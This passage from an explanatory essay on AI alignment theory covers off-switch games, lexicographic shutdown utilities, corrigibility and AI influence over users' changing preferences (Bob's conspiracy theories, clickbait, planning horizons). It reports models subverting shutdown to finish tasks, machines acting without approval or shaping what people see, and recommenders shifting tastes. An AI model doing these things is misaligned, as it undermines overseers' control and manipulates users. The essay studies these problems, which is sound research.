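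Broad priors also don't prevent the loss of deference. With irrelevant features, the robot learned the person's preferences more slowly, but it still became less obedient as it learned them.

### When each side sees something different

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the machine knows. But a machine that has read every line of a program may know much that its owner doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a version in which each player sees only part of the situation, and proves that the machine's best strategy may then be to sometimes act without asking, even if the human is perfectly rational and both players receive the same payoff.

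In one example, a woman asks an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Code that matches the operating system has a payoff of 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Modern code crashes version 1.0, for a payoff of -5, while legacy code fails harmlessly on version 2.0, for a payoff of -1.

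If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. This avoids refusals that would do harm, and lets her infer that the code is modern whenever the assistant asks.

If she knew everything the assistant knew, it could always defer without loss. But giving her more information does not always make the assistant defer more, as Garber and colleagues show with a second example. This example has three versions of the operating system and two types of code, and all combinations are again equally likely. The table gives the value of running the code.

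| Her version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that she can see only the digit before the point, so she can't tell 1.0 from 1.1. The best plan is for the assistant to ask every time and for her to approve only on version 2.0. This plan averages 1. If she can instead see the full version number, the best plan has the assistant defer to her less, running code A without asking and asking only about code B. She knows that any question concerns code B, so she refuses on version 1.0 and approves otherwise, and the average rises to 4/3. If the assistant still asked every time, she wouldn't know which code she was approving, and they could average only 7/6.

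Her payoff went up, so nothing has gone wrong by the standards of the game. But those standards depend on the assistant sharing her payoff, which a real owner can't easily check when she finds that a program has run without her approval.

The assistant could solve the problem by telling her exactly which code it has. It could then always leave the decision to her. But limited communication may make the problem worse. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the machine one more message to choose from changes its behavior from always waiting to almost never waiting.

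Garber and colleagues also consider a woman who draws no conclusions from being asked by the assistant. More information can lead her to worse decisions, because she acts on it without allowing for what the assistant knows. An assistant that could choose what she saw would sometimes do better by showing her less. In general, a machine whose only objective is to help may have a reason to affect what a person observes, if it expects this to improve her decisions. They compare this to earlier work in which a machine playing an assistance game had reason to tamper with a person's sensors.

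These games show that neither shared goals nor a rational human guarantees that a machine will defer. They don't establish how often these results would occur in practice, because the games last for one round and asking carries no penalty.

### Preferences that can't all be compared

A person's preferences are incomplete if she can't rank two options and doesn't regard them as equally good. For example, she might be choosing between a cheap file storage service and a more private one. Say the cheap service scores 8 for affordability and 2 for privacy, and the private one scores 3 and 6, so neither is better on both.

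A person pressed to choose between the cheap service and the private one has to weigh cost against privacy, and her weights may differ from day to day. With equal weights, the cheap service scores 5 and the private one 4.5. If she gives cost a weight of 0.4 and privacy 0.6, the private service scores 4.8 and the cheap one 4.4. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a perfectly rational person who answers this way looks to a machine like someone who makes random errors.

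A machine has no reason to defer to a person who makes mistakes if it has no doubts about its estimate of her preferences. Designers who force her to choose remove that doubt and, with it, the machine's reason to consult her. In 1,000 simulations where each machine learned from 30 error-prone choices, machines that ignored their uncertainty and kept only a single best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred.

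Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people say that they can't compare two options and having the machine learn several utility functions at once. They prove that no alternative is then strictly better than deferring to a rational person. This is weaker than proving that deferring is best, since the machine may be unable to rank its own options and may do nothing. They also argue that the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons is flawed from the start, because raters must pick a winner.

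Their other proposal concerns shutdown. They cite an experiment in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. To prevent this, a designer might give the machine a bonus for obeying a shutdown command. But with a bonus of 100, a machine that earns 10 per task would gain by disobeying if it could complete eleven more tasks. An infinite bonus fails because infinity plus 10 is no larger than infinity plus 5, so the machine's total reward would be the same whether it did its task well or badly.

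Ordinary utilities are Archimedean, which means that enough small gains always add up to more than any large one. Benavoli and colleagues drop this rule by using lexicographic utilities, which are non-Archimedean. The machine first compares its options by whether they comply with the human's instruction about shutting down, and considers the task only to break ties. They prove that such a machine never blocks a shutdown the human has ordered, never causes one the human hasn't ordered, and still tries to do its task well.

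The proof assumes that the value of obeying the command doesn't depend on the task. Designers also have to build in the priority, because a machine may fail to learn it from examples of people's choices. In the model, the human gives her command before the machine chooses, so the machine can't prevent it.

### Settling the goal in one round

A person can also lose control of a machine because it misreads her, and some designs try to make her actions easier to interpret. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a woman and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. They have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, the woman first. Shape 1 needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape 2 needs one at the side and one on top.

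A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person it is helping acts as if she were alone. If she wants shape 1, she must put her block at the side. If she wants shape 2, she can equally well start with the side or the top. When she places a block at the side, the robot raises its probability of shape 1 from b to 2b/(1 + b). If b is 0.2, the new probability is only a third, so the robot places its own block on top and completes shape 2. If she places her block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side, which also completes shape 2. Whenever b is below a third, she cannot get shape 1 with either move.

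Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot reason further, in four steps:

1. It works out what she would do alone under each goal.
2. It works out how a robot that took her actions at face value would respond.
3. It works out what she would do under each goal if she expected that response.
4. It uses these predictions to interpret what she actually did.

If she wanted shape 2, she would do better to start with the top, since the robot couldn't mistake that for shape 1. So if she places a block at the side, she must want shape 1, and the robot places its own block there too, even if it initially assigned shape 1 a low probability.

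They prove that in a certain class of games this method is optimal, and that the pair do as well as if the robot had known her goal all along. The computation takes little time because the robot doesn't have to plan for every belief it might later hold. The guarantee requires every possible goal to have its own signal, meaning actions that are best for that goal and for no other. Signalling also must not lower the pair's payoff, which excludes the earlier game with paper clips and staples. The result holds in the limit of perfect rationality, where she always chooses the better move, however small its advantage.

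Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked the method with calculations on the block example. The method makes the robot corrigible in the limited sense that the person in the example can steer it to any goal on its list. If she wants a third shape that the robot has never considered, she is in the same position as the people with the coloured paper clips.

### Making correction a goal in itself

Hard-coded shutdown and lexicographic priority don't depend on what the machine thinks of the person's judgement. The machine obeys her command even when it is certain she is wrong, which she needs if that certainty is mistaken. Carey proposes a small module that watches for shutdown commands and can override the rest of the system. Engineers could verify the module's code even if they can't verify everything else. The rest of the system must still have no incentive to disable or bypass the module. Carey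 thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't construct one.

Machines designed to put shutdown above everything else also obey people's mistakes. A car built this way would stop if a toddler switched it off, so its designers would have to decide in advance whose commands count. A machine that defers because it is uncertain what people want can in principle work out whose commands count, but it may get the answer wrong. Milli and colleagues favour machines that eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but want them to err on the side of obedience until their models are more reliable. A machine that always obeys its off switch may still have reason to persuade its owner that she doesn't want to press it.

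## What goes wrong when the AI can change the preferences it serves?

In every failure of deference described so far, the person's preferences stay the same. The basic assistance game requires this, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the possible values of θ as "static reward parameters". The off-switch game also fixes U, the action's value to the human. The machine may learn these values or get them wrong, but it cannot change them.

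Suppose an AI can change its owner's preferences, and it is considering an action she values at −5 (the numbers are only illustrative). If it proposes the action now, she will refuse, and the payoff will be 0. But if it first persuades her to value the action at +5, which reduces the payoff by 1, she will agree when it asks for permission. The whole plan is worth 5 − 1 = 4 by her new preference, but −5 − 1 = −6 by her old one.

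A machine that scores plans by the preference she ends up with will choose this plan, because it scores 4 and the alternative scores 0. The machine doesn't need to disable the off switch, since she no longer wants to press it. This doesn't conflict with the off-switch theorem, which doesn't cover what the machine did before it asked.

A machine that sticks to her old preference would reject the plan, but it would also resist a real change of mind. Suppose an assistant offers its owner a news briefing each morning and reads it if she says yes. It starts with even odds that she likes the briefing and assumes that she gives the wrong answer one time in ten. Each yes multiplies the odds that she likes it by nine, so after ten they are over three billion to one. Then she grows tired of the news and says no. Because the assistant assumes that her preference never changes, it treats the refusal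 as a mistake. She would have to refuse ten times to bring the odds back to even.

An assistant this certain has no reason to keep consulting someone it expects to err, so it may have stopped asking her by the time she changes her mind. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises a related problem for models trained on people's moral judgements. If the way someone decides can shift, a model trained on their answers from one period may fail to predict later ones, and only data collected over time can reveal the shift.

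### A model in which rewards can change

Carroll and colleagues devised the dynamic-reward model to describe such cases exactly. Its full name is the dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, and it has five parts:

- a set S of situations;
- a set Θ of "cognitive states" the person can be in;
- a set A of actions open to the system;
- a transition rule T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), which gives the probability of each next situation and next cognitive state;
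- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state θ.

The ordinary model, with its single reward function R, is the special case in which Θ has only one member. When Θ has more than one, the system's action can change the person as well as the situation, and the same event can have several scores. Alice's fast food scores badly under the preferences she had when she first asked for help and well under the preferences she ended up with.

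A person's cognitive state includes anything that affects how they evaluate events, such as beliefs, moods and preferences. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from them in that state. They would prefer not to count hunger or a corrected belief as a change of reward, but they doubt that any method can completely separate these from preferences.

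A single reward function could cover everything if θ were treated as one more feature of the situation, but the designer would still have to decide which θ to use when judging an event that the person sees differently before and after it. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen a rule for scoring whole histories, the problem can always be rewritten as an ordinary one with a fixed reward. The fixed reward encodes the rule already chosen, so the rewriting doesn't help anyone choose it.

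A policy is optimal with respect to a cognitive state θ if it has the highest expected total reward when R_θ is used to score every step, including steps the person goes through in some other state. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach. If such a policy exists, the system can adopt it, but otherwise someone has to decide which states' preferences count.

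### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his original state. Bob's rewards per step are as follows:

| Bob's state | The system does nothing | The system shows conspiracy theories |
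|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob originally wants the system never to show him such material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. By those preferences, never showing it is worth 10H over H steps, and always showing it is worth −100H. As a conspiracy theorist, he wants the system always to show it, which he values at 100H, while never showing it is worth −100H. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

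Now suppose the system scores each step by the state Bob is in at the time. The first dose of conspiracy theories costs 100, because he is still his original self. Each later one earns 100. Over H steps the total is

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2),

while doing nothing earns 10H.

| Steps | Always influence | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

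From three steps on, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

Carroll and colleagues give a second example, with exactly the same numbers as Bob's, in which it is less clear that the system should trust the person's original preferences. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once she has energy, she is glad of them and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would side with the later Diana, though the nudging may also be paternalistic. A rule that considers only the states, actions and rewards must treat Diana and Bob alike, so if the right answers differ, no such rule can get both right.

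The sum of 100(H − 2) justifies converting Bob only if the numbers are correct, rewards can be added up over time, and 100 points mean the same to both Bobs. If the original Bob minds so much, he could give a lower score, such as −100H for the first dose, so that conversion would never be worthwhile. But the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest would never end.

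### Influence compared with what?

People's preferences change anyway, so influence has to be defined against a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, under which the system always does nothing. The natural reward evolution is the course the person's cognitive states would take under that policy, or the set of possible courses and their probabilities. A policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best under it influences the person. Bob would naturally stay as he is, but over three or more steps, the best policy under the step-by-step sum always changes that course.

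The definition of an influence incentive doesn't depend on intention or harm. It covers a tutor whose best policy is to interest a student in history. It also covers side effects, as when a system's only objective is to act as randomly as possible and its actions happen to change people's tastes. Earlier definitions counted only cases where a system could score higher by controlling the person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because accidental changes aren't necessarily milder than ones that serve the objective.

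The weak point in measuring influence is the inaction policy. A news feed can't stay silent the way a personal trainer can, because it has to put something at the top. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the recommender's inaction, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Kanwal and Tran go further and argue that no system that structures people's interactions is neutral. If they are right, measuring influence always means comparing one design with another. Such a comparison can show that a feed makes people angrier than a chronological list would, but not that the list has no effect on them.

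Roboticists use a narrower definition. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) define influence as changing a person's behaviour in a way that improves the robot's own performance, as when an autonomous car edges into a lane so that the driver behind makes room. They also found that people adapt. Drivers who yield to the car the first few times may later speed up to block it, and robots that used existing methods lost their influence as interactions went on.

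This casts some doubt on the steady 100 points in Bob's example, which depend on him never getting bored or suspicious. Sagheb and colleagues criticize the assumption in dynamic-reward models that people's long-term responses follow fixed rules. But they don't conclude that influence fades by itself. Their own robots, which modelled how people adapt, kept their influence better over more than 25 interactions. The studies, with 11 people facing a drone and 20 driving a simulated car, measured what people did. This doesn't show whether their preferences changed, since a driver may yield and still want what she wanted before.

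### Reward as the person feels it

Bob's step-by-step sum is what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. The person's state at each moment judges that moment, and the system maximizes the expected value of

Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

Judging each moment by the preferences the person has at the time looks respectful, because people get to rate their own experience. It is also close to the objective of recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning. Their reward is usually engagement, such as a click, which depends on the user's preferences at that moment. The system can learn to change those preferences without explicitly modelling them. The user's changing tastes are part of the environment, and training favours any sequence of recommendations that leads to more clicks later, including one that does so by shifting those tastes.

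The match is only approximate. It requires the user's history to reveal their cognitive state, people in the same state to change in the same ways, and training to cover the states that matter. When these conditions fail, the system learns a blend of judgements from different people and states. Carroll and colleagues expect this blend to create influence incentives too, because it is unlikely to balance those judgements correctly by chance.

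Real-time reward can even favour influence that every version of the person opposes. In an example with two states, the person in the original state rates inaction 5 and influence 0. In the influenced state, they rate inaction 25 and influence 20. They prefer inaction by 5 points in both states, but influence moves them into the state with the higher ratings, while inaction moves them back. Over ten steps, the policy with the highest total reward influences the person nine times and stops only at the last step, for a total of 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. Never influencing them gives a total of 50.

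Carroll and colleagues would rather respect the judgement both selves share, though one could say that the person is better off for enjoying everything more. Adding up the points overrides that judgement because it requires counting a point in one state as equal to a point in the other, a comparison neither self was asked to make.

### Reward by the preferences a person starts with

The obvious remedy is to let the person's initial state, θ₀, judge everything:

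Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

Under this initial reward, the machine in the opening illustration would gain nothing by persuading its owner to favor the plan, because the plan would still be worth −6. Training a system on a reward model comes close to this objective if the system maximizes the reward model's score over a long interaction and developers don't update the reward model as people change.

In Bob's case, the result depends on when the system learned his preferences. If it did so while he was his original self, it never shows him conspiracy theories, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist, it always does. If he then loses interest, perhaps through a chance event, the system will try to convert him back, whatever he now wants. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, a term borrowed from discussions of how advanced AI might freeze the values of a whole society. They apply it to one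 person whom a system holds to an earlier set of preferences.

An AI can lock in a user's preferences while appearing to serve them faithfully. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user named Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. They expect the chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Regularly retraining the chatbot on his current preferences may not help, because it may already have kept them from changing.

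A system that optimizes initial reward can still have a reason to change someone. The outcome that a person values most today may be one that would change their values, and the system would pursue it anyway.

Carroll and colleagues show both problems in a variant of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game. A person and a robot make soup, and each serving takes three onions and one plate. Besides the game's score, the person gets θ points of enjoyment from each onion they put in a pot and 1 − θ points from each plate they deliver. Doing a job makes them like it more. After each onion, θ moves halfway towards 1, and after each plate it moves halfway towards 0.

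A player who starts at θ = 0 cares only about plates. Each soup offers three chances to enjoy an onion and only one to enjoy a plate, so a robot maximizing real-time reward has an incentive to block the plates until the player gives up, starts handling onions and comes to like them. A robot maximizing initial reward has an incentive to keep the player away from onions. If the player wandered across the kitchen and dropped a single onion into a pot on the way back, θ would rise to one half. The player would then want to handle more onions and would deliver fewer plates. The robot therefore gets in the way of the first onion, even if adding it would raise the score.

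### How far ahead the system plans

Designers can also vary the planning horizon, the number of steps whose rewards the system adds up. Some researchers recommended short horizons to keep the system from influencing preferences. Others found incentives to influence preferences even with a horizon of a single step, and work at YouTube suggested that a longer horizon could remove some of these incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these findings by separating three effects.

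A system with a longer horizon can learn more kinds of influence. If it takes twenty steps to change someone's mind, a system trained on ten-step interactions can't learn how to do it. A longer horizon also lets the system count benefits that come well after the influence itself. The system could convert Bob in one step, but it gained from doing so only when its horizon was at least three steps.

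Carroll and colleagues prove a general form of the payoff effect in their Theorem 1. It applies to a person with two possible reward functions, in a finite world without chance events. The person changes from one to the other, permanently, only if the system takes a particular action in a situation it can reach. If the system can earn a higher long-run average real-time reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, then every optimal policy changes the person when the horizon is long enough.

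The proof works because the system loses reward only while it is changing the user, then gains extra reward on every later step. If a recommender had to lose 10 points on each of 50 steps to change a user, and then earned one extra point per step, it would gain more than it lost if more than 500 steps remained after the change. Any fixed loss can be recovered this way, given enough steps. The result depends on counting distant rewards in full, since a system that discounted them heavily might never recover the 500 points. The conditions are also strict, and even Bob doesn't meet them, because he goes back to his old self when the system does nothing.

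The shortest possible horizon isn't always best, because a longer one also counts the later losses that influence causes. Carroll and colleagues show this with clickbait. A misleading headline gets more engagement than ordinary news at first, but it disillusions the user, who then engages less with later recommendations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that news gets 5 units of engagement and clickbait gets 8, but any item shown after clickbait gets only 1.

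A system that looks one step ahead serves clickbait to anyone not yet disillusioned, because clickbait scores 8 and news scores 5. A system that looks two steps ahead serves news first, because news followed by clickbait totals 5 + 8 = 13, while starting with clickbait totals 8 + 1 = 9. If it plans two steps ahead again after each item, it gets the same result, so it serves news every time and always leaves clickbait for the next step. If the interaction ended after two steps, it would serve clickbait second, because there would be no later step to affect.

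Influencing users can therefore be the best policy even at the shortest possible horizon, and a longer horizon can remove that influence. YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon might also make other kinds of influence worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender that abandons clickbait as its horizon grows but learns to make users addicted. Experiments are needed to find out whether real recommenders learn such strategies.

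The incentive for a single kind of influence can also appear and then disappear. In another of the paper's examples, the system chooses once, at the start, and keeps to that choice. Doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence loses 10 on each of the first two steps, then earns 9 on the third, with the reward falling by one each step after that.

| Horizon | Influence | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
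| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

Influence is the better choice at every horizon from 6 to 15 steps and at no other. A designer who cut the horizon from 20 steps to 10 to prevent an incentive to influence preferences would therefore create one.

A system's horizon can also be hard to identify. In 2016, YouTube picked each video separately, by how much it expected that video to add to watch time over the whole session. When developers repeatedly deploy a system like this, record how long sessions last and retrain the predictor on the results, they are following the steps of a standard reinforcement learning method, even though the system looks short-sighted because it chooses only one item at a time. Each retraining estimates how well the current policy does over a session, and picking the item with the highest estimate improves the policy.

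Carroll and colleagues argue that with accurate enough estimates, this process ends at the policy that is best for the whole session. Real platforms don't reach that policy because good estimates are hard to get, users and content keep changing, and filters alter the final list. Still, a designer who wants to know how far ahead a recommender effectively plans should look at the longest period its metrics cover, even if it chooses only one video at a time.

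## Which of a person's changing preferences should the system serve?

Real-time reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and initial reward can hold him to whatever he wanted when the system first learned his preferences. Changing the planning horizon does not reliably fix either problem. A designer therefore has to decide which of Bob's judgements counts: the one he makes now, the one he will make later, the one he would have made without the system, or the one he would make if he knew better. Carroll and colleagues compare six more rules for deciding this and find that each either rewards influence people may object to or restricts the system to doing very little.

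### The would-be poet

One of their test cases, adapted from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, involves a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate the life. If the assistant then stops encouraging him, he will give up poetry and his old ambition will return.

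In Carroll and colleagues' example, Derek scores each step of his life as a poet at −10 once he is living it. The other numbers here are invented. Suppose each step is a year, Derek scores a year of poetry at +10 while he still dreams of it, and he always scores a year of ordinary life at 0. He would then value ten years of poetry at 100 before he starts and at −100 once he is a poet.

A system that serves Derek's initial preferences talks him into poetry and keeps him at it for ten years. Carroll and colleagues call this outcome undesirable, though they accept that readers may disagree, and people do admire artists who suffer for their work. But once Derek is a poet he no longer believes in the work, and the assistant keeps pushing him because of a wish he has lost. Optimizing real-time reward, which served Bob badly, works better here. The system leaves Derek alone because each year he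 spent as a poet would score −10.

### Judging by the end, or by a life without the system

Final reward lets the person's last cognitive state, θ_H, judge everything:

Σ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

The argument for final reward is that people refine their judgements over time, so their last view should be their best. The rule fails because it also rewards the system for changing people so that they end up easy to please. Under real-time reward, converting Bob scored higher than doing nothing only from three steps on. It scores higher after just one step under final reward, because the converted Bob rates the conspiracy theories at 100, while the original Bob rates doing nothing at 10.

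Derek fares even worse. The best policy under final reward keeps him writing until the last step and then stops encouraging him. His ambition then returns, and he gives the years of writing a high score even though he hated them at the time.

Some economists and lawyers evaluate "nudges", the small changes governments use to steer people's choices, by whether people end up better off in their own judgment. This test has a similar weakness. As Pettigrew (2022) explains in *Nudging for changing selves*, people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

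Sometimes a person will later wish they had chosen differently, whatever they choose. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. It would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise them, and she would then wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, discusses someone who would prefer to be unmarried if they married, and married if they didn't. Advice to do whatever one will later be glad of can't help either of them choose.

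Another rule uses the preferences the person would have had without the system. It weights each possible cognitive state by its probability at that time under the inaction policy:

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

This rule avoids one kind of lock-in, because the standard changes as the person's preferences would have changed without the system. It also removes the system's reward for making the person easier to please. But it doesn't account for improvements that only the system could bring about. If Charlie, the user of the therapy chatbot, would never have questioned his unhealthy patterns of thought on his own, the rule measures the therapy against the standards he would have if he still endorsed those patterns.

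The imagined person can also be a poor judge of what is happening to the real one. In the earlier clickbait example, users find clickbait more engaging than news until it disillusions them. If doing nothing would mean showing ordinary news, the imagined user, who would have existed without the system's influence, has not been disillusioned. That user still prefers clickbait to news, so the system keeps showing clickbait forever to the real user, who has long since stopped enjoying it.

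Bykvist would object to the whole approach, because he argues that when someone asks what is prudent, it doesn't matter what they would have thought of a life if they hadn't lived it. That seems right for the disillusioned user but is harder to accept for Bob, because once he has converted, the only version of him who would object is the one who never saw the conspiracy theories.

### Ruling influence out

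A designer can also forbid the system from influencing the person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues propose maximizing real-time reward using only policies that leave each of the person's future cognitive states exactly as likely as if the system did nothing. The system can then serve current preferences but earn no extra reward by changing them.

This protects both Bob and Derek, but only because the system does nothing for either of them. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, the rule allows only inaction. Even explaining Alice's diagnosis to her would break the rule, because beliefs count as part of a cognitive state. The rule works better for narrow tasks, such as choosing the cheaper of two identical train tickets, which an assistant could do without changing what its user wants from life.

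A less direct way to discourage influence is to have the system consider one step at a time and maximize only R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). It then can't give up reward now to make the person easier to please later. But influence can also increase reward immediately, as in the clickbait example. Such a system would leave the original Bob alone, but if it started serving him after his conversion, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories. It would also encourage Derek to write. Because it never plans ahead, it would be a poor tutor for any subject that takes more than one lesson.

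### What a better-informed person would want

Perhaps the designer should pick one set of preferences, θ*, as the right one and score everything by it:

Σ R_θ*(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

Carroll and colleagues call this privileged reward. The best-known candidate for θ* is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as the goal for AI. It is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Yudkowsky meant humanity's shared wishes, but the idea can also apply to one person. It resembles an older theory in ethics, which holds that the right judgement is the one an ideal observer would make, someone fully informed, impartial and calm.

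The idea explains why many people would discount the converted Bob's opinion. They think he has been misled and would reject the conspiracy theories if he knew the facts. The idea also explains why they might side with the energized Diana, if they think of her as Diana at her best.

But nobody can put Bob into the ideal state and ask him, so the system would have to infer his idealized preferences from what the ordinary Bob says and does. That means separating his mistakes from his wishes, and Carroll and colleagues cite work showing that this is impossible in general from behaviour alone. Designers can add assumptions about which behaviour is a mistake, but those assumptions then largely determine which preferences the system serves. In the Amsterdam snack experiment, for instance, a designer could treat the chocolate as a lapse and the fruit as the true preference, although the results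 didn't favour that reading over the reverse.

Even the right θ* might not protect the person. If a fully informed Derek would still rank poetry above happiness, the system would make him a poet, and the actual Derek would be as miserable as before.

### A veto for every self

The last of the six rules avoids choosing between a person's selves by requiring all of them to agree. Carroll and colleagues call a policy π unambiguously desirable if

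EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ.

Here EU_θ(π) is the total reward expected from policy π when every step is evaluated using the preferences in state θ. A state is reachable if at least one policy could bring it about. Several policies may pass this test, so the system must also pick one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one self's judgement without being worse by another's. The full rule, ParetoUD, requires both conditions.

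It does allow some influence. Suppose Diana's trainer could put her running shoes by the door instead of nudging her. Tired Diana scores the shoes at 12 and doing nothing at 10, while energized Diana scores the shoes at −50 and doing nothing at −100 (the scores for the shoes are invented). Both prefer the shoes to doing nothing, so the trainer may put them out even if they get her moving. The trainer may not nudge her, because tired Diana scores a nudge at −100.

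With only the two original options, the trainer must do nothing. Likewise, each time Bob is shown conspiracy theories, his original preferences score it at −100 instead of 10, a loss of 110. His converted preferences score it 200 higher, but the rule doesn't let one self's gain make up for another's loss. Even a policy that showed him one item in a hundred steps would fail.

| Rule | Bob, starting as his original self | Derek, starting with his ambition |
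|---|---|---|
| Final preferences | Converts him | Keeps him writing until the last step |
| Preferences without the system | Leaves him alone | Keeps him writing |
| Current preferences, influence banned | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| One step at a time | Leaves him alone | Encourages him to write |
| One privileged set | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

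The rule counts all reachable states, so it gives a veto even to selves the system could create but never does. A system able to turn its users into people who resent being helped would have to satisfy those people too. Giving a system more ways to change someone therefore adds vetoes, which can only make the test harder to pass.

Carroll and colleagues took the idea behind this cautious rule from game theory, where a deal should leave nobody wishing they had stayed out of it. They suggest that if no action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. But inaction isn't neutral. The converted Bob scores it at −100 a step, and the rule allows that loss because its baseline is a world without the system. The rule protects Bob, but it also leaves Diana on the couch because her numbers are the same as his.

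Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive answer to what is optimal when preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having settled the question.

### Parfit on past and future desires

Philosophers had already studied this problem as a question about how people should choose for themselves. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues against what he calls the Self-interest Theory, the view that it is rational to do whatever is best for oneself over a whole life. Under this theory, people may favour themselves over others, but they must give equal weight to what they want or value now and at every other time in their lives.

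Parfit thinks the Self-interest Theory is unstable because it allows reasons to differ between people but not between times. Under the theory, I needn't give up my happiness for a stranger's. But I can also ask why I should give up what I care about now for something I will care about only later. In Parfit's view, if a reason can hold for me and not for you, it can also hold for me now and not at another time. In the simplest form of the rival view, which he calls the Present-aim Theory, I have most reason now to do whatever best fulfils my present desires.

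It follows that a person can lose a reason to promote an aim when their aims change, and may later gain a reason they don't have now. Pettigrew describes Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician, then lost the desire completely and committed herself to particle physics. Friends invite her to join a band on the same day that a university offers her a place. On Parfit's view, the years of wanting to be a musician give her no reason to join the band. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, summarizes this view as the claim that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about, and doubts that Parfit has made the case for it.

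Under the Present-aim Theory, Derek would be free to stop being a poet as soon as he hated it. But an assistant that always planned by his present aims could keep persuading him to write whenever the ambition came back, then letting him stop when he hated it. Parfit was also writing about people acting on their own aims. Under his theory, Alice should act on what she wants now, but that leaves open whether her assistant may change what she wants.

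### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew disagrees with the idea that only present values should count. In a later essay, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he suggests that someone facing such a choice should see themselves as a collective of selves with different values. His book gives the collective a decision rule, which scores each outcome x by a weighted average of what the past, present and future selves think of it:

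U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x).

The weights add up to one, and the person compares options by the expected value of U.

In one of his cases, Aneri has to choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She values conformity only slightly more than self-direction, so by her present values conservation suits her and police work would frustrate her. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. As a police officer she would come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her now.

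Suppose, ignoring her past selves for simplicity, that her present self scores conservation at 10 and police work at 4, but her future self would score police work at 11 if she joined the police. If she chose conservation, her values would stay the same, so her present and future selves would both score it at 10.

- With equal weights, police work scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 11 = 7.5, and she should choose conservation.
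- With a weight of 0.1 on the present and 0.9 on the future, police work scores 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 11 = 10.3, and she should join the police.

The answer changes when the future self's weight passes 6/7, or about 0.86. The rule can select a compromise that serving only the present or only the future would miss, but someone has to choose the weights. The rule also requires the selves to score on a common scale. If the future Aneri had used numbers twice as large, police work would have won 13 to 10 even with equal weights. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether such comparisons between selves are possible.

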